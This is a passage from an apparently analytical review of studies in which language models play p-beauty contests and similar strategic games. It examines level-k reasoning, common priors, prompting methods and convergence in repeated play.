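*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) avoids most of this problem by describing only the opponents. Kim gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the contest with p = 2/3 and no stated group size. In one prompt, Kim told the models that their opponents were humans, in another that they were other AI models, and in a third that they were "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times in October 2025, writing its reasoning before its guess. Kim ran the reasoning models at their maximum thinking settings. The table shows the median guesses of nine of the models.

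| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |

Kim classifies 21 of the 28 models as self-aware because they guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans, and no higher against models like themselves than against AI models in general. Their median guesses were typically 20 against humans, 0 against AI models and 0 against models like themselves. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, either didn't distinguish between the opponents or ranked them in the wrong order. Kim concludes that self-awareness emerges as models improve, and that self-aware models consider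 themselves more rational than other AI models, and other AI models more rational than people. Kim uses "self-aware" in a functional sense and makes no claim about consciousness.

The large difference between human and AI opponents is well supported, but a model doesn't need any idea of itself to produce it. It only has to associate the label "AI" with careful calculation, as it does the label "game theorist". GPT-4o's average guess fell from 23.70 to 5.90 when Alekseenko and colleagues replaced students with game theorists as its opponents, and that drop isn't evidence of self-awareness.

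We could learn something about how a model sees itself only from the difference between "other AI models" and "AI models like you", and that difference is small. Among the 21 models, Kim reports a mean difference of 1.15 points between the two medians and a median difference of zero. The selection method also helps produce this result. Kim counted a model as self-aware only if its median was no higher for models like itself, so none of the 21 could have contradicted the conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose median rose by half a point, went into the other group.

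The effect does seem to be real, though. The mean guess was lower for "AI models like you" for 23 of the 28 models, higher for four and the same for one. But a model could guess lower even if it considers other AI models equally clever. If its opponents are like it, it can expect them to choose the same number it does, and this leads it to 0, the only number that equals two thirds of itself. Describing the opponents as copies of a different model would help to tell these explanations apart. If that lowered the guesses just as much, the words "like you" would matter because they make the opponents alike, and we wouldn't need self-awareness to explain the result.

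The exact wording may matter too, as Kim acknowledges. The prompts printed in the methods section use the phrase "AI models", but the results section quotes them with "advanced AI models". If the models saw "advanced", the prompt gave them a reason to expect strong opponents.

These expectations were reasonable for people but less accurate for AI models. In a large group, a guess of 20 is right if the others average 30, which is lower than the average of Nagel's students and higher than that of the newspaper readers. If all 28 models had entered one contest with their average guesses against "other AI models", the overall average would have been 8.6 and the target 5.8, so a guess of 5 would have beaten 0. Thirteen models typically answered 0 against other AI models. That answer assumes lower guesses than Kim's results show, unless "other AI models" is taken to mean only the strongest ones.

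### People also guess lower against models

People make a similar assumption about AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player contest with p = 2/3 and a £3 prize, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models, and the number of students who chose 0 rose from 3 to 11. By Kim's reasoning, people also rank AI models as more rational than humans.

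The students were wrong about their opponents, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes gave them the contest in February 2024. The mistake didn't hurt the students' chances of winning, because any number below 50 beats two players who choose 50. A student who chose 0, for example, would have been 22.2 away from the target, while each model would have been 27.8 away.

Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. The second reason is odd, since the players would also share the prize if they all picked 25. Still, the answers show that a guess of 0 can come from different beliefs about an opponent.

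The order of the games may explain some of the drop. Every student played against people first, and may have understood the contest better by the time they played against models. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several other versions before the relevant contest against people. In those sessions, the average guess fell by only 4.1 points, which could be due to chance. The share choosing 0 still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, though this is weaker evidence than the result for the whole group.

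Barak and Costa-Gomes also asked the students to predict one another's guesses in a two-player contest. Only 17 of the 72 had made a guess that plausibly fitted their own predictions, although 59 found a winning reply in a larger contest when they could see everyone else's numbers. Most students could therefore calculate a best response, but didn't choose one that matched what they said they expected. Inferring their beliefs from their guesses would often have given the wrong answer.

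### Measuring beliefs and actions separately

To find out whether models do the same, researchers have to measure their beliefs without inferring them from their choices. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (2026), in *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest*, tried this in a repeated beauty contest by prompting models to set out their beliefs, aims and intentions. Larger models were better at tracking their opponents' next moves. The prompts also exposed inconsistencies that poor guesses alone couldn't have revealed.

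Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, went further and looked inside the models. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. In one set of games, a model repeatedly chooses between two actions against an opponent that plays each action with a fixed but hidden probability. The researchers compared the following:

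- what they could predict about the opponent from the model's internal activity, using a simple statistical model called a probe;
- what the model answered when they asked it about the opponent;
- which action the model chose.

The paper also reports versions of the comparison in a card game and in a word game with a hidden impostor. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tests. More importantly, the models made poor use of the information the probes found in them. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more on average than the model's own play. Llama got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play, and best-responding to the probe's estimate would have closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

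We can't conclude that Llama "believed" what the probe found. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes on the correct answers, so a probe shows what information the model contains, which may not be what the model uses. In this game, the opponent's strategy is easy to estimate by counting its past actions, and a simple predictor that saw only the history did almost as well as the probe. But the same gap appeared when the researchers used the models' stated beliefs instead. The models often failed to choose the best response even to their own answers about the opponent.

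Sobotka and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity to match the belief that the opponent had a different strategy. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the choices more but didn't reliably improve them.

The models' choices weren't even consistently better when their beliefs were more accurate. In a harder set of games, the prompt listed two types of opponent, and the model had to work out which one it faced. The two larger models chose the best response most often in the version where the probes were least accurate at identifying the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have reacted directly to the payoffs and past actions, without working out the opponent's type.

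These models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which probably made it harder to connect a belief with an action. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before it answers, which DeepSeek trained on text from R1. The model played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each against five simple programs. Das and Dube stopped its written reasoning after each sentence and measured how likely it was to name each type of opponent and how likely it was to defect.

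The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its decision to cooperate or defect. The belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning when the opponent was a program that always defects, and 88% of the way through when the program copied the model's last move. The decision typically settled only at 98%. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the decision better than the other way around. This fits Zhang and Sarkar's finding that models' written predictions about their opponents nearly always matched the depth of their own moves.

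So reasoning may help a model act on its beliefs, although the two experiments used different models and games. It doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are right. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying the copying program, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. Changing its answer was not always bad reasoning, because the model could see only the last ten rounds, and once both players keep defecting, a program that copies looks the same as one that always defects.

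A model can choose well even when it is wrong about its opponent. Against a program that played at random, the model identified its opponent only 26% of the time but had an 87% probability of choosing the best action. Defecting is the best reply to a random player, and the model tended to defect whenever it was unsure.

### The common prior

Economists usually assume that each player best-responds to her own beliefs and that the players' beliefs fit together. Under the common prior assumption, everyone starts with the same probabilities, and people disagree only because they have received different information. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used this assumption to explain why rational players would end up in an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player best-responds to the others' strategies, but the definition doesn't explain how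 she knows what they will do.

Aumann's conclusion involves correlated equilibrium, which can be defined using a mediator. The mediator draws a combination of choices at random, from probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only her own choice. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's instruction carries no information about anyone else's.

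Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which each player either yields or holds firm. Both earn 6 if both yield, and nothing if both hold firm. If only one yields, she earns 2 and the other earns 7. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only her own move. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or hold firm, so she expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. A player told to hold firm knows that the other will yield, so she gets 7 from obeying and 6 from disobeying. Both players therefore do best to obey, and they average 5 each, compared with 4.67 in the equilibrium where they randomize independently.

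The theorem starts from a list of possible states of the world, each of which specifies everything that matters, including what every player does. The players assign the same probabilities to these states, and each then learns something that narrows down which state is the true one. If every player in every state does the best she can given what she has learned, the players' choices form a correlated equilibrium, even without a mediator. Requiring rationality in every state is Aumann's way of formalizing common knowledge of rationality.

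The proof is short. Whatever a player learns, her choice earns at least as much on average as any alternative. So no rule for changing her choices would earn more when averaged over everything she might have learned. If everyone uses the same probabilities to take that average, this is the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

Without a common prior, the theorem still holds in a weaker form, but it rules out very little. Aumann gives an example of a zero-sum game in which each player expects to win 3 on average. Both are rational, but they assign different probabilities to the same outcomes, and each thinks she will outguess the other. Level-k players are similar, because each expects to be exactly one step ahead of everybody else.

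Aumann defends the common prior assumption by arguing that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing about probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and argues that this defence is purely formal.

### What a guess above 0 rules out

In some versions of the beauty contest, everyone choosing 0 is the only correlated equilibrium. This happens when players can eliminate every other number by strict dominance, which means removing a choice only if some alternative, possibly a random mixture of other choices, earns more whatever the others do. The familiar argument that removes everything above 66.7, then everything above 44.4, does not meet this standard. For example, 99 would win if everyone else picked 100, so it is a best response to a possible, though implausible,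 belief.

Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, worked out exactly which numbers survive. With at least three players, whole numbers from 0 to 100, a fixed prize for the closest guess and p no greater than 1, 0 always survives, and a higher number m survives only if

p ≥ (2nm − n) / (2nm − 2)

For m = 1, the right-hand side is n/(2n − 2). If p is below this value, only 0 survives. With 18 players the value is 0.529, so 1 is eliminated at p = 1/2 but survives at p = 2/3. The table applies the rule to several contests that researchers have given to models or people.

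| Players | p | Numbers that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 or 0.7 | 0 |
| 18 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 18 | 2/3 | 0 and 1 |
| 24 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 24 | 2/3 | 0 and 1 |
| 15 to 18 | 4/3 | all of them |

The last row follows from a separate rule for p above 1, under which every number survives unless p is greater than half the number of players. So none of the guesses by Kader and Lee's models at p = 4/3 was irrational in this sense, although level-k reasoning predicts that the models would raise their guesses and they did not.

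Where elimination works, it is slow. Seel and Tsakas show that a suitable mixture of 99 and lower numbers always does better than 100, so 100 is eliminated first. But 99 can be eliminated only after 100, 98 only after 99, and so on. With 18 players and p = 2/3, it takes 99 rounds to eliminate everything except 0 and 1, and each round after the first requires another level of belief about the other players' rationality.

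A guess of 20 in one of these contests means that either the players are not all rational or they do not commonly believe one another to be. Tan and Werlang showed in 1988 that players who are rational, and commonly believe one another to be, will choose only numbers that survive elimination, whether or not they share a prior. Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior as well as rationality and common knowledge of it, but the lack of a common prior could not explain the guess on its own, so the guess is not evidence about whether the players share one.

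Copies of a language model have the same training, and if they also receive the same prompt, they come closer than any two people to having always received the same information. So if any players have a common prior, these copies do. Yet in Kim's experiment, Claude 3 Opus typically guessed 11 when told that it was playing "AI models like you". If it took this to mean copies of itself, different priors probably don't explain the guess.

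We can't tell from the guess alone which of the remaining assumptions failed. With 18 players and p = 2/3, for example, a rational player would choose 22 if she expected the others to average about 34, perhaps because she doubts that they are rational. She might instead think that they are all rational but doubt one another's rationality, in which case the assumption that failed is the one about what the players believe about each other. A player who doesn't reason about the others at all might choose 22 because it feels about right, and a language model might choose it because 22 appears so often in descriptions of the game. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to ask each player what she expects the others to choose and what she thinks they expect from her, then check whether her guess fits her answers.

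## Can a prompt change how many steps ahead a model thinks?

Some prompts try to make a model think further ahead by giving it a method, such as predicting each opponent's move and then responding to it. Others give it a belief about its opponents, for instance that they are other AI models, or a role, such as a professor of game theory. A prompt can combine several of these. Kim's prompt, for example, describes the opponents and also tells the model to take a deep breath and think step by step. All three approaches can lower a model's guess in a beauty contest, but a lower guess doesn't always win.

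### A program that asks about each opponent

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, turned the level-k model into a program that queries a language model several times before each move. A setting, K, controls how many layers of prediction it uses. At K = 1, the program gives the model the rules and the past rounds and asks for a move. At any higher K, it works as follows:

1. For each opponent, the program runs itself at K − 1 from that opponent's position, using that opponent's past moves.
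2. It gives the model all the predicted moves and asks for the best reply.

With four opponents, K = 2 takes five queries, one to predict each opponent's choice and one to make the language model's own. At K = 3, each of the four predictions takes five queries, so the total is 21. K is one higher than the level in the level-k model, because K = 1 is the language model's direct answer.

The main test was a beauty contest with five players, 10 rounds and p = 0.8. Players chose whole numbers from 1 to 100. All players tied for closest to the target won the round, but nobody won if all five chose the same number.

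In one printed example, the program predicted that the four opponents would choose 50, 57, 45 and 55. It passed these numbers to the model as the prediction of "another game expert". The model averaged them to get 51.75, multiplied by 0.8 to get 41.4, and recommended 41 or 42. It left its own number out of the average. With that number included, the choice that exactly matches the target is 0.8 × 207 / (5 − 0.8) = 39.4. A choice of 41 would still win if the predictions were right, because the target would be 39.7 and the nearest opponent, at 45, would be more than five away.

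Zhang and colleagues compared K = 2 with six other ways of prompting GPT-4. They also ran a survival game in which five residents bid each day for enough water for only one of them, and those who go without lose health. The table gives averages over seven kinds of opponent, except for depth of reasoning, which comes from the first guess. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

| Prompting method | Depth in round 1 | Rounds won | Days survived (of 10) | Tokens per guessing game |
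|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.25 | 16% | 6.5 | 15,000 |
| Think step by step | 1.25 | 42% | 7.4 | 25,000 |
| Play a "game expert" | 0.89 | 41% | 7.6 | 19,000 |
| Sum up lessons after each round | 0.45 | 24% | 4.8 | 41,000 |
| Revise after a second query gives advice | 0.89 | 37% | 7.7 | 152,000 |
| Predict opponents and choose in one answer | 0.57 | 40% | 6.2 | 32,000 |
| K-Level Reasoning, K = 2 | 1.18 | 65% | 9.0 | 125,000 |

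K-Level Reasoning did best in both games. Extra text alone doesn't explain this, because the method in which the model revises its answer after advice used more tokens and won far fewer rounds. In one run, the advice was to rule out numbers below 40, when it would have been sensible to rule out those above 80. The model then raised its guess from 40 to 56.

The advantage was smaller in less structured tasks. In a two-player negotiation over fruit and vegetables, K-Level Reasoning won 59% of the time, compared with 54% for thinking step by step. Zhang and Sarkar point out that a one-shot version of this negotiation can't distinguish level 2 from level 0, so the result is weak evidence about depth of reasoning. In role-played social situations, K-Level Reasoning did not significantly improve GPT-4o's score, but it raised Llama 3.1 70B's overall score from 2.98 to 3.52.

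### More steps or better predictions?

At K = 3, GPT-4's first guess implied a depth of 1.89. Zhang and colleagues calculate a depth of 1.91 for newspaper readers and take the similarity as a strong sign that the method gives models beliefs about other players' beliefs. But at K = 3 the program has the model reply to predicted moves twice, while the readers had to decide for themselves how many steps to take. GPT-4's depth of about two therefore mainly shows that it followed the procedure.

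The number of steps doesn't explain the wins either. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 took about as many steps in the first round as it did at K = 2, but won far fewer rounds overall. The advantage probably comes from better predictions as the game goes on. K-Level Reasoning predicted the average more accurately than the method that predicts and chooses in one answer. In one example of that method, GPT-4 predicted that every opponent would repeat its last number, although numbers in this game tend to fall. Asking the model to play from each opponent's position makes it more likely to predict that opponents will adjust too.

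Zhang and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 adapts by having it play against four copies of a simple program. The table shows the share of rounds GPT-4 won.

| What the programs choose | Direct answer | Step by step | Predict in one answer | K-Level, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 65% | 87% | 80% | 97% |
| The last round's target | 1% | 12% | 6% | 75% |
| The last round's target, with random variation | 6% | 15% | 14% | 18% |

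The second row fits this explanation. A player who expects the programs to repeat their last numbers will aim close to the last target. The programs also choose that target, so the player fails to get below them. K-Level Reasoning usually got below them, but with random variation it won 18%, the same as the "game expert" role. The paper also mentions an "Adaptation Index" but doesn't define it.

The method helps stronger models more. Against the full set of six programs, it raised the average win rate from 13% to 18% for Llama 2 7B, from 18% to 35% for GPT-3.5, and from 26% to 65% for GPT-4. The method is not much use unless the model can make reasonable predictions and work out the reply.

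### Predicting an opponent who doesn't matter

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) used a similar procedure for the two-player beauty contest in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*. Their program prompts a model to predict the opponent's guess, counts the layers of belief in the model's explanation ("I think that she thinks…"), and then prompts the model for its own guess. They reworded the rules to make models less likely to recognize the game. In a second experiment, they told two of the models to play as first-year students or as professors of game theory.

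They compared the models with the 132 students and 130 professionals in Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment. The levels come from the average guesses.

| Player | Average guess | Level | Layers of belief in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.57 | 0.84 | not measured |
| Professionals | 27.73 | 1.45 | not measured |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
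| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku as student | 28.9 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku as professor | 25.2 | 1.69 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o as student | 14.0 | 3.14 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o as professor | 10.5 | 3.85 | 2.40 |

Trencsenyi and colleagues conclude that Haiku plays much like the professionals. However, Alekseenko and colleagues give a different average for the professionals, 21.73, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. If 21.73 is right, Sonnet is the closest match.

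None of the models ever chose 0, a guess that can't lose in this game, although some of the students and professionals did. The procedure may have made 0 harder to find, because its first step is a prediction that a player doesn't need. Both models guessed about 4 points lower in the role of a game theory professor than in the role of a student, but they still didn't choose 0, which such a professor should know is the solution.

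GPT-4o's guesses imply almost four steps of reasoning, but its written explanations contain only about two layers of belief. It may have started from a number below 50, or chosen a low number without working through the steps.

### Prompts in the 11–20 game

Gao and colleagues tested whether any prompt would make models play the 11–20 game like Arad and Rubinstein's students. The table gives the average request in their 2024 experiments, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the students' requests in brackets. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 if they are identical.

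| Prompt or training | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only, in English | 19.00 (0.50) | 15.51 (0.42) |
| Think step by step | 19.00 (0.50) | 16.10 (0.40) |
| "Rational" player | 19.00 (0.50) | 15.26 (0.53) |
| "Human" player | 19.00 (0.50) | 15.27 (0.53) |
| Rules in Chinese | 19.99 (0.56) | 17.51 (0.38) |
| Rules in Spanish | 19.15 (0.45) | 15.11 (0.62) |
| Rules in German | 19.01 (0.49) | 18.09 (0.48) |
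| Worked examples choosing 18, 19 and 20 | 12.52 (0.39) | 17.79 (0.22) |
| Worked examples choosing 11, 12 and 13 | 14.37 (0.48) | 14.00 (0.58) |
| Access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper | 18.49 (0.13) | 18.54 (0.20) |
| Fine-tuning on the students' choices | 17.42 (0.01), GPT-4o | 17.41 (0.03) |

Neither role changed GPT-4's request, and both had the same effect on GPT-3.5's average, but when Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October, GPT-3.5's averages for the two roles differed by 0.7. Language had a larger effect than role. With the rules in Chinese, GPT-4's request was nearly always 20 instead of 19, which would lower its measured level from 1 to 0. Giving models the age, income, religion and other details of 143 real Americans didn't make the models' requests more varied or more like people's.

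Worked examples changed GPT-4's average more than any other prompt. Gao and colleagues say the models mostly copied the examples, but the models may sometimes have continued a pattern instead. After examples that chose 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 asked for 14 every time, which is the next number counting up. After examples that chose 18, 19 and 20, Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1, close to 17, the next number counting down.

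GPT-4 went much further. The examples explained requests of 20, then 19, then 18, with a longer chain of reasoning each time, and GPT-4's average request fell to 12.5. That would count as seven or eight steps of reasoning, but it is bad play because requests that low would have earned far less against the students than a request of 19, and equilibrium players never make them.

Only the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave requests that a statistical test could not distinguish from the students'. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal parameters through further training, here on 108 choices in the same proportions as the students', with reasons that Gao and colleagues reconstructed from the original paper. They think GPT-4o simply reproduced this data, and they didn't test the fine-tuned model on other games. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on many psychology experiments,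 didn't match the students (0.20).

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, did test whether such a match carries over to new games. They wrote prompts that gave GPT-4o different depths of strategic reasoning and used the students' data to choose how often to use each prompt. The mixture closely matched the students' choices. They then had 4,500 people play 1,500 games randomly sampled from a set of 883,320 new ones. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without these prompts, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes fitted one version of the 11–20 game but failed on others.

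This is good evidence that prompts can make a group of simulated players behave more like people in new games. It doesn't show that GPT-4o on its own reasons as deeply as people, because the prompts set the depths and the human data determined the mixture. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic.

### Toward equilibrium or toward winning

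A method can move play toward equilibrium if the model repeats it enough times. Zhang and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma. Two K = 1 players cooperated in all 10 games, while two K = 3 players betrayed each other in all 10. Mutual betrayal is the equilibrium, but it leaves both players worse off than cooperation. A single best reply should have been enough to reach betrayal, yet a K = 2 player betrayed a K = 1 player in only three of 10 games.

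To win a beauty contest, a player has to reason further ahead than the opponents, but not too far. GPT-4's direct first guess in the contest with p = 0.8 was typically about 47. Against four opponents who all choose 47, any number from 20 to 46 wins. Reasoning one to four steps down from 50 would therefore win, while five steps or the equilibrium choice of 1 would lose. In the experiment, moving from K = 2 to K = 3 lowered the win rate against direct answers from 82% to 77% and raised it against K = 2 opponents from 52% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that being one level ahead is best. That makes sense, but each figure comes from only 100 rounds, so both differences could be due to chance.

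A belief about opponents helps a model win if the belief is accurate and the model can work out the best reply to it, as Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually did in Zhang and Sarkar's ring game. Such a belief leads the model to play the equilibrium only if the model expects its opponents to play it too. That would explain why many of the models in Kim's study guessed 0 against other AI models, even though a slightly higher guess would have done better.

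A role doesn't reliably do either. The "game expert" role raised GPT-4's win rate in the guessing game from 16% to 41%, but it also made GPT-4 write about six times as much. In the printed examples, the direct answer is "I choose 45", while the "expert" works out that 0.8 × 50 is 40. The role may have helped mainly by getting GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. If so, it should help a reasoning model much less, but none of these role experiments included one.

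## Does repeated play bring models to equilibrium?

When language models play the beauty contest several times and see the results of each round, most of them end up near equilibrium, much as people do. A player can get there with very little reasoning, so this doesn't necessarily mean the models have learned to reason further ahead.

### One step per round is enough

Suppose p is 2/3 and everyone guesses 2/3 of the previous round's average. Then

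average in round t = first average × (2/3)^(t − 1)

If each player takes one step of reasoning per round at p = 2/3, a first average of 37, about what Nagel's students chose, falls to 24.7 in round two, 7.3 in round five and 0.96 in round ten. Nobody has to know that the equilibrium is 0. At two steps per round, the average would fall below 1 in round six. At p = 4/3, one step per round would take a group from 50 to 66.7, then 88.9, and then to the limit of 100 in round four.

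A player may not need even one step of reasoning about the others. Experimenters usually show players the target after each round, and a player who copies the last target guesses exactly 2/3 of the last average. Copying the last winner's number often gives a similar result.

Arriving at equilibrium therefore says little about depth of reasoning. To measure depth in later rounds, researchers count steps from the previous average instead of from 50:

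depth = ln(guess / previous average) / ln(p)

If the previous round's average was 22.5, a guess of 10 is two steps of reasoning from that average, but almost four steps from 50. When steps are counted from the previous round's average, Nagel's subjects reasoned no more deeply in later rounds.

### Ten rounds against copies of the same model

Kader and Lee had each of their six models play ten rounds in a group of eleven copies of itself, once with p = 2/3 and once with p = 4/3. After each round, they told every copy the average, the target and whether it had won, but not which copy won or what number it chose. Each prompt included the history of all earlier rounds.

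By round ten, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash was close to equilibrium in both versions, and the reasoning models generally got close sooner. At p = 2/3, Gemini's guesses fell only to about 15. If they started near 50, that is three steps in nine rounds, where each step multiplies the guess by 2/3.

Kader and Lee conclude that with enough feedback, models can achieve higher orders of strategic reasoning, especially the standard models. But their results could occur without any increase in reasoning depth, because a group that starts at 50 and takes one step of reasoning per round reaches 1.3 by round ten, which is close to 0.

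The reasoning models' speed is also hard to interpret. At p = 2/3, o1 started at about level 2, or 22.2. If the average then moves one step per round, it falls below 1 in round nine, compared with round eleven for a group that starts at 50. The lower first guess alone would therefore put o1 two rounds ahead. Dividing each round's average by the previous one would show whether o1 also took larger steps, but Kader and Lee don't give these ratios in their discussion of the results.

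The human data come from two experiments, by Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) and by Weber (2003). People converged much faster with p = 4/3 than with p = 2/3, as expected from the arithmetic. The reasoning models followed a path similar to people's at p = 2/3 and seemed to converge faster than people at p = 4/3. However, eleven copies of a model tend to move together, whereas in a group of eleven people, one person who ignores the trend pulls the average back toward the middle and slows everyone down. Faster convergence could therefore come from the players being more alike rather than better at the game.

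### What happens when every copy wins

Groups of similar players can also fail to move toward equilibrium. Lu had groups of ten, made up of two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, play five rounds with p = 2/3. The prompt showed every past choice, the average, the target and the winner. Ten copies of PaLM kept choosing numbers around 50, even though the target was about 33 each time. When the group included even one copy of GPT-3.5, PaLM's numbers fell too, and they generally fell faster with more copies of GPT-3.5.

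Lu concludes that mixed groups speed up learning and may lead some models to reason more deeply. A simpler explanation is that some models copy the winner. If ten players all choose 50, they tie and share the prize, so a player who copies the winner will choose 50 again. If one player chooses 33, that player wins alone and the others have a lower number to copy. Lu reports that PaLM's explanations included following the winner's last choice, which supports this account. GPT-3.5 gave a wider range of reasons, such as taking two thirds of the last average, and ten copies of it lowered their numbers even when they played only each other.

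Lu also had the two models play against programs that always choose 0, and told the models that some of their opponents would do this. Against nine such programs, PaLM sometimes switched to 0 in the second round, while GPT-3.5 lowered its choices gradually. PaLM had seemed the weaker player in the one-shot contest, but copying the winner was the best strategy here.

Choosing 0 isn't always best, even when some opponents are programs that always choose 0. If a share s of the group chooses the same positive number x and everyone else chooses 0, the target is (2/3)sx, which is closer to x than to 0 whenever s is more than 3/4. So nine copies of GPT-3.5 that all choose the same number beat a single program, but five copies lose to five programs. Lu's results match this. GPT-3.5 earned prizes in the group with one program but earned nothing in any round in the evenly split group. In the group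 with one program, a copy that moved to equilibrium early would have lost its share of the prize.

In a separate set of 30 sessions, nine different models played six rounds together and could see up to three past rounds. Claude 1, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all chose numbers near 0 by the sixth round. Yet no model averaged more than about 1.4 steps of reasoning in any round, counting from the previous round's average. GPT-4 reasoned more deeply than GPT-3.5 from the second round on, but GPT-3.5 earned more in every round. Llama 2, however, kept choosing at random and usually failed to finish the game.

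### Twenty rounds with thirteen models

In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a longer contest with p = 2/3, in which ten copies of a model played 20 rounds. They scored each model as 100 minus its average choice over all rounds. The table converts some of these scores back to averages and adds two imaginary groups that take exactly one step per round.

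| Group | Average number over 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) | 36.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.4 |
| *One step per round, starting at 50* | 7.5 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.7 |
| *One step per round, starting at 33.3* | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 |

The best models did about as well as a group that starts in the thirties and takes one step per round. But we can't tell from an average whether the guesses started low or fell quickly. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average of 4.6 fits a start of 31 with one step per round, or a start of 51 with two. Either way, deep reasoning isn't needed to explain these results.

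Copies of GPT-3.5 started at or near 50, and their numbers fell slowly, by much less than one step per round. Huang and colleagues say the model's choices depended mainly on the outcome of the previous round, not on working out the best strategy.

Huang and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. GPT-3.5's average guess was 52 at temperature 0 and 34.6 at temperature 1. More randomness may have helped because the model was imitating winners. At temperature 0, copies of the model with the same prompt should nearly always give the same answer, so they all win and have no lower number to imitate. At higher temperatures, some copies guess lower by chance and win, which gives the others a lower number to imitate. They don't test this explanation, but it would account for both their result and the one from Lu's PaLM groups.

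They also compare GPT-3.5's average of 34.6 with the 36.7 that Nagel's subjects chose, and conclude that the model is closer to people than to equilibrium. This comparison is misleading, because Nagel's figure comes from the first round and GPT-3.5's averages all 20 rounds. In the first round, GPT-3.5 chose about 50.

### A repeated game without convergence

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) argues that models don't learn from round to round at all. On this view, a model recalls the level of reasoning it associates with a type of game and keeps to it, without revising its beliefs about the other players. Teo's beauty contest had only one round, so the evidence about repeated play comes from a different game.

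That game is the public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. In Teo's version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens on balance, but the group receives 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens per round, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who cares only about her own earnings earns the most by contributing nothing in the last round, whatever the others do. If everyone expects this, contributing in round nine can't encourage cooperation in round ten, so they contribute nothing in round nine either, and so on back to the first round. Economists call this argument backward induction.

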